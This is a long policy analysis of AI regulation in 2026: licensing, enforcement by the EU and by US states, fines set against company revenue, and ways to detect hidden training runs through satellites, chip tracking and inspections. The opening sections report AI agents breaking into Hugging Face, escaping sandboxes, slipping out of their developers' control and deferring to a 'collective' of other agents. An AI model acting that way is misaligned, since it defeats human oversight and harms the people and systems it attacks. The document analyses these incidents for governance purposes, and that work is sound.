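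The Hugging Face breach left an unusually full record, including tens of thousands of messages between agents, but people still disagree about why the agents acted as they did. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first treated the breach mainly as a security problem and later concluded that the models had used misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. The UN panel suspects that training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, while Khlaaf blames a faulty reward. According to Mother Jones, one agent wrote "We should obey collective" and was apparently persuaded to try an experiment that would make it fail its own task. That could be a form of loyalty, or text that resembles loyalty because the model learned from human writing.

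An engineer trying to prevent another break-in would have to consider which of these explanations is right, although a court could forbid the break-in without deciding. If the cause was one badly designed test, a better test might fix it. But if training had produced a general tendency to break rules to get results, the same behaviour could appear in quite different work, including work on the next model.

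Even a perfect test of a model's goals wouldn't settle whose goals should count. A model that always obeyed its developer would follow an order to spy on its users, but one that refused such orders might also refuse a legitimate order to shut down. The Finnish and Norwegian call is for AI to remain under "human direction, oversight and control", which avoids choosing a set of values but doesn't specify which humans should direct it. Agreeing on a value wouldn't be enough either. In Bostrom's example, an AI told to maximise happiness might destroy all life and run computer simulations of happy thoughts.

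For now, legislators can write laws around limits that people with very different values share, such as bans on AI systems hacking or resisting shutdown. These limits protect people as long as somebody can notice a violation and stop it. A superintelligence might plan in ways no inspector could follow, so supporters of a ban on developing one think its goals would have to be right from the start.

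Governments could measure how well auditors do by having a separate team train some models with hidden faults, mix them with sound ones and ask the auditors to identify the faulty ones. If the auditors found all 300 hidden faults, for example, the calculation used earlier for clean tests would put their miss rate below about 1% with 95% confidence, at least for faults of that kind. Faults that arise by accident may be harder to find than planted ones, so the auditors should also examine older models whose failures only the organisers know. Governments would need to repeat the exercise with each generation of models. An authority would have grounds to license the next generation if auditors still found faults as reliably as before, and to refuse licences, while people could still correct the models, if auditors began to miss more.

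## Whether governments can make AI companies comply

Licensing depends most on compliance, because an authority that refuses a licence still has to make the company obey. A ban needs compliance too, because a treaty binds governments, and each government must then control its own developers. Koonin expects companies to move abroad or publish their models if supervision becomes too strict. People who think state power will set the limits rely less on any particular statute, but they also assume that governments can control the companies in their territory.

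### What the laws require

The EU, California and New York have all passed laws that apply to frontier developers. The table gives their main duties.

| Law | Before and during training | At release and afterwards | Who checks | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notify the Commission of models above $10^{25}$ FLOP; assess and reduce severe risks | Keep technical documents; summarise training data; report serious incidents | The Commission's AI Office | 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
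| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks; send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Publish a report on each new model; report critical incidents | The state's attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish and follow a safety plan | Report incidents within 72 hours | A new state office and the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

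None of these laws lets an official order a company to stop a training run. The EU comes closest. Developers must address severe risks, including loss of control, and the AI Office can test models itself and demand corrections (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The office can also restrict a model's sale, and it can test a model before release (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). But these powers govern access to the European market, and a company could keep training a model that it never sold there.

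SB 53 mainly requires companies to disclose information. Its full duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to MultiState (2025). Lawmakers weakened the bill before passing it, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. They cut the top penalty from $10 million to $1 million, excused false statements made in good faith, and narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. They also removed public access to companies' assessments of the models they use internally, which now go to the state only as confidential summaries. An earlier draft would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the final law does not.

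California returned to auditing in September 2026 with SB 813. The law gives the state until January 2028 to certify private organisations that can test frontier models, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. A companion law creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, CIO Dive reports. These laws may produce better auditors, but they don't give anyone the power to act on a bad audit result.

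### What officials have done so far

The AI Office sent its first requests for information within a month of gaining its enforcement powers in August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set of questions about safety, security and outside evaluation, and another, sent to more than 30 companies, about copyright and training data. Companies can be fined for giving misleading answers. Several Chinese companies also had to reply, according to *KI-Angriffe*, an agency report based on an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible.

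In October the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' break-ins over the summer and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It now plans to open formal proceedings against both companies by January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The EU AI Act exempts research, but people familiar with the plan told Bloomberg that the break-ins might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Commission takes that view and the courts accept it, the Act would cover some of what developers do before release.

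California has gone further, using laws that were not written for AI. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in the autumn as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued the company on 16 November, alleging that it had knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

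The suit accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that Bonta wants \$2,500 for each violation, and that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The penalty would be \$200,000 per defendant if a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, but \$2.5 billion if it counted a million misled users. Bonta also wants the court to take any profits from the alleged misconduct and order OpenAI to change its practices. A California judge could enforce such an order because OpenAI is based in San Francisco.

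In September, Florida's attorney general asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing any new model without independent safeguards and approval (WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026)). That would amount to a licensing system for one company, run by a judge. But the state law he cites provides for injunctions that are effective "throughout the state" (Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*), so an order might not reach a data centre elsewhere. In November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX to suspend further development. No court is known to have granted either request.

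### Why growth weakens a fine

A company that cared only about money would break a rule whenever it expected to gain more than it expected to pay. If it gains $G$ by breaking the rule, the fine is $F$, and its chance of being caught and fined is $p$, it breaks the rule when

$$G > pF.$$

Anthropic's annualised revenue, or run rate, grew from about \$1 billion to \$9 billion during 2025. Its revenue for the year was therefore below \$9 billion, and the most the EU could fine it in 2026 was below

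$$0.03 \times \$9 \text{ billion} = \$270 \text{ million}.$$

By May 2026, Anthropic's annual revenue run rate had passed \$47 billion, or about \$129 million a day. The largest possible fine would have cost it about two days' revenue. A 3% fine would cost a company with steady annual revenue 11 days' revenue. With a one-in-four chance of being caught, Anthropic's expected penalty would be \$68 million, about half a day's revenue.

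Even these figures probably overstate the fine. If the run rate rose at a steady percentage rate through 2025, revenue for the year would have been

$$\frac{9 - 1}{\ln 9} \approx \$3.6 \text{ billion},$$

which would make the ceiling about \$109 million, or 20 hours' revenue in May.

Suppose obeying a rule would delay a model by a month and reduce that month's revenue by a tenth. At the May rate, the delay would cost about \$390 million, more than the \$270 million ceiling, so the fine alone would not deter the company even if it were certain to be caught. A company that spends most of its income on chips would notice a fine more than its revenue suggests, but obeying would still cost it more. Its managers may obey anyway because they care about their reputation, the law or safety.

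A later decision can make the European fine larger. If the Commission decides a case in 2027, it would probably base the fine on 2026 turnover. If that turnover were \$40 billion, the maximum fine would be \$1.2 billion, though a company growing this fast would be earning much more by the time of the decision.

The American penalties are smaller. SB 53's maximum of \$1 million equaled about 11 minutes of Anthropic's revenue in May. A bipartisan draft of a federal law would have charged up to \$1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). At the maximum rate, a single violation lasting nine months would cost Anthropic as much as its maximum EU fine, and the company would save money by ending it sooner. ControlAI's proposal to imprison individuals avoids the problem of growth, since a manager's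 sentence would not depend on the company's revenue.

### Would losing a market work better?

A ban on sales costs a company more as it grows, and lasts until the company complies. If Europe provided a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, exclusion would cost the company about \$26 million a day at the May rate, and after 11 days it would have lost more than the \$270 million fine. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam makes a similar point about businesses that use AI. He expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, and thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a business more than a fine.

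European customers would lose the product too, and they would complain to their governments. The Commission also has to consider how the US government would react. When it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation, as Soares (2026) recounts in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Exclusion would cost an AI company far more than the fine cost Google, so the US response could be harsher.

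Market exclusion works best on a company that needs customers to pay for its next model. It would have little effect on a developer backed by rich investors or a government, which could keep training and use the result internally. This weakness is serious for superintelligence, because the builder might expect to gain more from using it than from selling access to Europeans.

### What companies have done voluntarily

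Some developers have paused work without a law requiring it. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August. In late September it reported that it had stopped all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models after an agent got out of a training sandbox. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Anthropic also suspended some riskier training for several weeks.

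These decisions show that a developer can stop quickly and will sometimes give up revenue to do so. But in every case, the company itself decided what to stop and when it would be safe to restart. OpenAI's spokesman said the company would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards, whereas Florida wants an outsider to make that judgement.

Anthropic once promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it removed that promise, and it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. A developer that pauses alone risks being overtaken, but if every developer followed this policy, none would pause in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

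OpenAI's 2026 pauses did not stop the other companies either. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, a period that included the start of both pauses. OpenAI's spokesman asked for policies covering "the entire AI industry — not just one company". Sam Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI should not train models without an extremely strong case that people could control them. Florida's lawyers quoted such remarks back at the company, writing that AI executives had "asked the government to tie them to the mast". Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, rejected a coordinated slowdown and said that any lab whose experiments were unsafe should shut down (Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*). Nvidia benefits when labs buy more chips, but his remark is a fair challenge to executives who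 call their own work dangerous but continue it.

### Testing by invitation

In May 2026, federal officials discussed requiring clearance before the release of some frontier models, which Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, compared to drug approval (The National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*). The June executive order instead made testing voluntary, although Ball thinks companies had little choice in practice. The order gives the government some influence over releases, but developers can legally decline the test.

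The White House Accord is voluntary too. Its signatories were Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, and Huang. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* calls it a statement of principles that commits the companies to "robust internal controls". None of the layers that Business Standard lists requires a company to stop, and the accord does not commit companies that did not sign it.

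A public promise can still become legally enforceable. Bonta claims in his suit that OpenAI's assurances about safety were deceptive, and SB 53 lets him penalise a large developer that fails to follow its own published plan. Such enforcement helps with companies that have already made strong promises, but it also gives their lawyers a reason to weaken the next version. Only a law that sets the plan's minimum content can prevent that.

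### Can Washington override the states?

Most of the binding American rules come from states, and the Trump administration has spent a year trying to remove them. An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for certain broadband funds. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a law under which states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" (Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026)). The Federal Trade Commission then proposed a statement that conflicting state laws were already invalid. None of these measures is a statute, and the privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor an agency alone can override state law (Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*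 (2026)).

Congress can override state AI laws. The main House bill, the FRONTIER Act, covers developers that train models using more than $10^{26}$ operations, and it originally would have barred states from adding their own requirements for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. After the Democrats won both chambers in November, the bill's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, proposed overriding only state laws weaker than the federal one. She also wants audits and disclosure when AI helps to build new models, and may go ahead without her Republican co-author, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

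The difference matters for superintelligence because a federal maximum would prevent states from requiring more than disclosure until Congress changed the law, while a federal minimum would let California later add a power to stop training. Industry groups want one national standard. Matt Schruers, who heads one of them, told a panel in December that inconsistent rules would be especially expensive for smaller businesses (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That is a reasonable objection to fifty definitions of a chatbot, but frontier laws apply to a handful of companies with billions in revenue, which can afford to comply with two or three of them.

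### Who would do the checking?

Regulators have far less money and expertise than AI companies. The June draft of the federal law would have given the government's AI testing centre \$300 million over three years. The yearly average, \$100 million, is less than Anthropic's revenue for one day in May. In Europe, an open letter summarised by Uuk objects that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. It calls on the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results.

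Investigating a modern incident is also expensive. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues used about \$400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free, according to McNerney's office. A levy on all developers could pay for such investigations instead.

Both governments have begun to hire experts. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. Bonta announced in 2025 that he would recruit an AI expert and "investigative technologists" (Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025)). Legal powers can also make up for some missing expertise. For example, an official can demand a list of the times a model escaped without understanding its weights. But Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered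 its detailed questions, so the office still does not know how large the problem is.

### Lobbying

Companies have good reason to spend money to weaken these laws, and some laws have become weaker. Besides the cuts to SB 53, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a milder one in May 2026, after xAI and the Justice Department had sued but before any court ruled. EPIC said the new version removed important safety and testing requirements. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, accused OpenAI of trying to gut SB 53 and of using a subpoena to intimidate the bill's supporters. OpenAI said it had only suggested harmonising the bill with other standards, and that the subpoena concerned its litigation with Musk (The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*). This doesn't prove that lobbying caused the changes, since legislators can have their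 own doubts about a bill.

The industry has also lost often. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. In 2026 Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law even though Schruers' group had asked him to veto it (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)). Lobbyists seem to have more influence over the details of a bill, such as the size of a penalty, than over votes the public is watching. That hurts enforcement, which depends on such details.

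### Would the companies leave?

Strict rules do not appear to have driven AI developers out of California. In 2026, the year after it passed SB 53, the state attracted \$366 billion of AI-related venture capital, far more than all other states combined, according to the Los Angeles Times. Half of that money was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and it helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. California sued OpenAI even though it had a strong financial reason to leave the company alone.

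A company's location also gives officials power over it. In 2025 the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, could have complicated or even halted its plan to become a for-profit company (The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025)). The European rules apply to any developer that sells in Europe, so a company cannot avoid them by moving.

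But SB 53 puts very little burden on frontier developers, so their decision to stay in California is weak evidence of what they would do if a state could halt their training. A developer could keep its staff and offices in San Francisco and train in another state or country, and a law that applied only to data centres within California would not cover that training. A rule that applied to the company wherever it trained would be harder to avoid, and a federal one harder still, because the United States also controls exports of the chips a foreign data centre would need.

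The European proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could provide the first good evidence on compliance. If the Commission ordered changes to internal testing and both companies made them, that would show regulators can influence work done before release. If the companies paid a fine and changed nothing, or withdrew from Europe and carried on, Koonin's case would be much stronger.

Officials could also measure how often they catch violations. Suppose a company reports 80 incidents, and inspectors who search its records independently find 40, of which 30 are on the company's list. This suggests that the company reported about three-quarters of its incidents and that the true total is about 107, or higher if there are some that neither can detect. Officials could then replace the guess for $p$ in the earlier calculation with an estimate. The hardest case is a company that is ordered to stop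 a training run while its rival keeps going. Compliance in that case would remain untested until a legislature gave someone the power to issue such an order and they used it.

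## Whether forbidden development abroad could be detected

A ban depends most on detection, because a government that stops its own developers needs to know that its rivals have stopped theirs. International licensing inspectors would also have to find developers who never applied for a licence. Governments can't sabotage a project they haven't found, and a bargain between the United States and China would be hard to keep if neither could check on the other. If detection fails, the case for resilience is stronger, because somebody could build dangerous AI despite the treaties.

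Koonin thinks AI development leaves no outward sign inspectors could find, while Scher and colleagues would look for the chips and electricity that frontier training needs. Koonin is right about small training runs and Scher and colleagues about large ones, so the dispute is partly about how large a forbidden run would have to be.

### How large a run could stay hidden

The chip in the earlier examples does $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second. For a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP, a single chip would need

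$$\frac{10^{25}}{4 \times 10^{14}} = 2.5 \times 10^{10} \text{ seconds},$$

or nearly 800 years. A thousand chips would finish in about 290 days and draw roughly 1.4 megawatts, as much as a little over 1,000 American homes. A run of $10^{27}$ FLOP in the same time would need 100,000 chips and 140 megawatts.

The power figures assume 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers, networking and cooling. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) puts it at about 1.5 kilowatts, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses about 1. The last column of the table draws on Koopmanschap and Barten's judgement of what outsiders could find.

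| Training run | Chips needed to finish in 290 days | Power | Could outsiders find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{24}$ FLOP | 100 | 0.14 MW | Probably not; it has no distinctive outward sign |
| $10^{25}$ FLOP | 1,000 | 1.4 MW | Hard to tell from an ordinary commercial building |
| $10^{26}$ FLOP | 10,000 | 14 MW | Usually, unless a state hides it |
| $10^{27}$ FLOP | 100,000 | 140 MW | Very likely, though a state might still hide it |

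Satellites can pick out data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 chips gives off about 10 megawatts of heat from a building of perhaps 2,000 square metres, so it usually needs cooling towers or very large chillers. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only 3% of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same sort of chiller as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Joshua Clymer's program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones.

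Electricity records can help investigators find data centres, which draw nearly constant power day and night. But cold stores and cryptocurrency mines do too, and investigators need the utility's cooperation. Including smaller sites also makes the search much larger. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. If a search wrongly flagged 1% of the larger group, inspectors would have to visit 100 to 300 sites unnecessarily.

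Most of this evidence comes from sites that nobody was trying to hide. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state could put 100,000 chips under the sea to hide them, at great expense, but that satellites would probably detect the construction and that an underground site or a disguised industrial building would be likelier. Any large site would also need constant repairs. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would have about 47 interruptions a day, while one on 1,000 chips would have one every two days. A government hiding the larger site would have to conceal a steady traffic of technicians and spare parts.

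A competent state could probably hide a training run of $10^{25}$ FLOP and might hide one of $10^{26}$, but would struggle to hide one of $10^{27}$. These limits will rise as chips improve. If new chips did three times as much work per watt, the $10^{26}$ run would need less than 5 megawatts, and satellites might not detect it. A government willing to wait could also use fewer chips for longer. But these estimates cover only the final run, and a real project would also need computing for experiments and failed attempts.

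A secret training run of $10^{25}$ FLOP would achieve little today, because companies openly train models with much more compute. Under a worldwide halt, it could be among the largest new runs anywhere, and its owner could keep improving the model while everyone else observed the halt.

### What this means for the proposed limits

MIRI's draft treaty would forbid training above $10^{24}$ FLOP, which 100 chips could reach in 290 days without attracting attention from outside. Sixteen chips, the most the draft would leave unmonitored, could reach it in five years at the chip speed used here. Scher and colleagues estimate two years because they assume a faster speed, about $10^{15}$ useful operations a second from each chip. At the slower speed, 16 chips would reach the reporting threshold of $10^{22}$ FLOP in 18 days and the limit on further training of existing models in six months. They would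 draw about 22 kilowatts, roughly as much as three home car chargers.

Scher and colleagues expect sites with 100,000 chips to be easy to find and sites with 10,000 to be fairly easy, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000. They propose that each government search its own territory for smaller clusters, using sales records, interviews with data centre technicians and police powers, while international inspectors watch. This should work well against companies and private citizens, but less well against a government that is hiding its own chips, because that government would be running the search.

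*A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* would ban training only above $10^{27}$ FLOP and require licences from $10^{25}$, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of treaty proposals. Rival governments would have a good chance of detecting violations of the higher limit. But if better algorithms keep cutting the compute needed by a factor of three each year, a site with 1,000 chips could match the results of a $10^{27}$ run today in about four years. A limit that governments can enforce with satellites may therefore be too high to be safe.

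### Counting chips from the factory

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes concentrating on tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Inspectors would record each new chip at the factory, then follow it through testing, packaging and assembly to a declared site. Under MIRI's draft, countries would update their registers of large clusters at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would stay on the register until inspectors certified its destruction.

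This is practical because so few companies can make the parts. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips. But China is developing its own supply chain, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories too.

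Chips that companies have already sold are harder to track. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It has matched only 15% of them to specific buildings, although it was looking just for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving around a million unaccounted for. If these performed like the chip in the examples, a tenth of them could complete a $10^{27}$ run in 290 days.

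Many of that million chips probably belong to ordinary businesses that Epoch has not identified, so the figure is not an estimate of smuggling. Barnett points out in *The Closing Window* (2026) that smuggled chips are especially hard to count because they may leave no formal records. Export controls make chips slower and more expensive to obtain, but even a small amount of smuggling could supply a secret project. If 1% of the 20.2 million chips went missing, those 202,000 chips would be enough for two hidden runs of $10^{27}$ FLOP or about 200 of $10^{25}$.

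Barnett also warns that governments might stockpile chips before a ban starts. A government that hadn't done so would still have to prove it, perhaps by letting foreign inspectors into military data centres. If it refused, its rivals could not tell whether it was protecting ordinary military secrets or hiding an AI project.

### Learning what a known data centre is doing

Koonin is right that a data centre's exterior doesn't reveal what its chips are doing. To find out, inspectors have to go inside or install equipment that sends them data. The table compares these methods with those for finding sites. Its last column is partly inferred from how each method works.

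| Method | What it can detect | How ready it is | What it may expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting | Missing or diverted chips | Feasible for new chips if factories cooperate | Customers and stockpiles |
| Satellite images | Large sites, especially during construction | In use | Little that is not already visible |
| Electricity records | Large, steady loads | Usable where utilities cooperate | Unrelated industrial or military activity |
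| Physical inspection | Undeclared chips or tampering at a site | Could start at once | Site layouts, security and nearby secret work |
| On-chip location reports | Chips that have moved | Two to five years for strong protection | Each chip's general location |
| Secure processors beside chips | Forbidden work on equipped chips | Under two years to design and test one version | Little if the design works; otherwise code and data |
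| Re-running declared work | False records | Needs a data centre that all sides trust | Code, data and training methods |
| Limits on data links | None directly; they make large training runs inefficient | Needs minor changes to existing technology | Little, since inspectors don't see the code |
| Intelligence and whistleblowers | Secret projects and false declarations | In use | Spies' sources and unrelated secrets |

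Physical inspection is the most useful method that is ready now. Inspectors can count the chips, then leave cameras to show whether anybody moves them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also suggests comparing each building with its design plans to find hidden rooms, and checking the records of companies that supply data centre equipment. Scher and Thiergart say that most of the more technical methods they studied need years of research, but that access to the site can often replace them.

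On-chip location reports would need less access. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret digital key. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server's message must come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers in different places can narrow down the chip's location. But anyone who extracted the key could answer from another location. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop chips that could withstand covert tampering by a state, and in 2025 they knew of no significant progress since that estimate.

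Inspectors could learn what the chips are doing by keeping accounts of their computing work. The operator would declare each job, and inspectors would try to show that too little undeclared time remains for a forbidden run. At a large site, these accounts have to be very accurate. In 30 days, 10,000 chips can do about $10^{25}$ operations. Even if inspectors could account for 90% of those operations, the remaining 10% would be enough to reach MIRI's $10^{24}$ limit.

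Inspectors can test these accounts by running some of the declared jobs again to see whether they get the same results. Suppose an operator disguises forbidden training as 300 ordinary jobs, and inspectors choose 1% of all jobs at random. Their chance of missing every false one is

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05,$$

or about 5%, if a false job always fails the check. But they need the code and data for any job they repeat, which a company or an army may want to keep secret. Scher and Thiergart propose doing the checks in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, and admit that this is "a tall order".

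A simpler method is to limit the connections between chips. In training, chips must constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust the model's weights, whereas a chip answering users' questions sends out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and slow links to the outside. The slow links would make it hard to combine thousands of chips for a large training run. But a single group could reach $10^{24}$ FLOP in about 226 days, so inspectors enforcing MIRI's limit would need smaller groups or other checks.

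Secure processors could eventually make it possible to verify more about AI development while exposing less confidential information. One design places a processor beside each AI chip to record samples of the chip's memory and control its connections, inside a case that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests using such devices to prove that a developer had kept to a size limit or passed agreed safety tests. They provide no information about data centres that don't have them.

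### Spies and whistleblowers

Technical checks work best on chips that inspectors know about, so finding a secret project may depend on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. Agencies could watch for unusual hiring, payments or chip rentals, and staff inside the project could report it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers these the most effective ways to find covert projects, and suggests anonymous reporting channels, rewards, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than \$2 billion since 2010.

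A large project gives investigators more people to approach. Recruiting many leading AI researchers secretly would also be hard, because so few people can advance the frontier. A small team of loyal officials, however, would be much harder to penetrate. Authoritarian governments can also threaten team members' families, so they might learn far more about a rival than the rival learns about them. A spy agency that does find evidence may be unwilling to show it to other countries, which would make it hard to justify an inspection or a sanction.

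### Checking what researchers do

A research ban is harder to enforce than a limit on large training runs. Scher cites a study of the methods used to build two major models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed around half of those methods with less computing power than eight H100s, or about $10^{21}$ FLOP in total. The 16 chips that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored could do that much computing in less than two days.

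Many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, and researchers need more chips to find out which ones. To catch secret developers when they seek those chips, Scher would have inspectors review the code for training runs on monitored chips and look for unfamiliar methods. A secret team might invent a better algorithm on a small cluster, but it would risk exposure if it ran it in a large declared data centre. These inspections would not stop a team that also had a large hidden data centre.

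Scher lists 28 measures in all. Organisations whose permitted work is close to forbidden research would face the most supervision, including resident auditors and software on employees' computers. They might have to register research plans in advance and let inspectors see results before publication. An AI system could search their code and report only likely violations, so human inspectors would not see trade secrets. But inspectors would have to make sure it examined all the code and that nobody could fool it. Inspectors could also test an organisation's new models for improvements that its declared work doesn't explain.

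Whistleblower programmes, interviews and signed statements from employees could begin quickly, but most checks on how chips are used need more development. Scher also includes lie detectors, though he acknowledges that scientists have not shown them to be reliable for screening. He warns that governments could use some of these measures to suppress legitimate research or political opponents.

A ban might still slow research considerably even if some people broke it. Scher informally guesses that making the work illegal would reduce total effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, because most companies and researchers obey the law and investors would leave. At the threefold yearly rate, algorithms cut the compute needed tenfold in about two years. If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, the same cut would take about 21 years. Scher calls his guess speculative, and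 a few talented people could have an outsized effect.

Automated research would make the ban much harder to enforce. A government that wanted secret research could run copies of a capable model on hidden chips instead of recruiting hundreds of experts. Inspectors could scan what models do in declared data centres for signs of forbidden research, which would raise fewer privacy objections than monitoring people. But users might disguise the work, and the scan would miss copies running elsewhere.

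### Splitting up a run and copying a model

Developers may also learn to train one model across many small sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to splitting bank deposits to stay below a reporting limit, and warns that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if such methods keep improving. Slow connections between sites make this kind of training difficult, and it is unclear whether it can keep up with the best centralised methods.

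Spreading a run across more sites also gives investigators more chances to find one. A $10^{27}$ FLOP run in 290 days would need 100 sites with 1,000 chips each, even if the slow connections between them caused no delay. If investigators had an independent 5% chance of finding each site, they would have a 99.4% chance of finding at least one. But finding one would not necessarily lead them to the others or prove what the whole network was doing. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters and having internet providers help spot unusual traffic, though a competent government might disguise that traffic.

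Detection matters less if a dangerous model already exists. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A country that stole or downloaded such a model could use it without a large training run for satellites to find. It could also train the model further at a hidden site, where 100 chips could exceed MIRI's limit of $10^{23}$ FLOP for such training in about 29 days.

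A government that had trained a dangerous model and then agreed to delete it could show inspectors an empty disk, but could not prove that nobody had kept a copy. Barnett therefore considers the creation of such a model almost impossible to undo, unlike a refusal of inspections, which a state can later reverse. Detection is most valuable before a dangerous model exists, when violators still need to assemble many chips.

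### What a field trial would have to show

Two governments could test much of this before agreeing to a ban. The organisers could select existing data centres with about 100, 1,000 and 10,000 chips, along with a few that one team had deliberately concealed, and a second team would search for them. Only the organisers would know all the locations. To show with 95% confidence that it could find at least 95% of sites of a given kind, the search team would have to find all 59 in a random sample of that kind. Koopmanschap and Barten's conclusion that searchers can find sites with 10,000 chips rests on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better.

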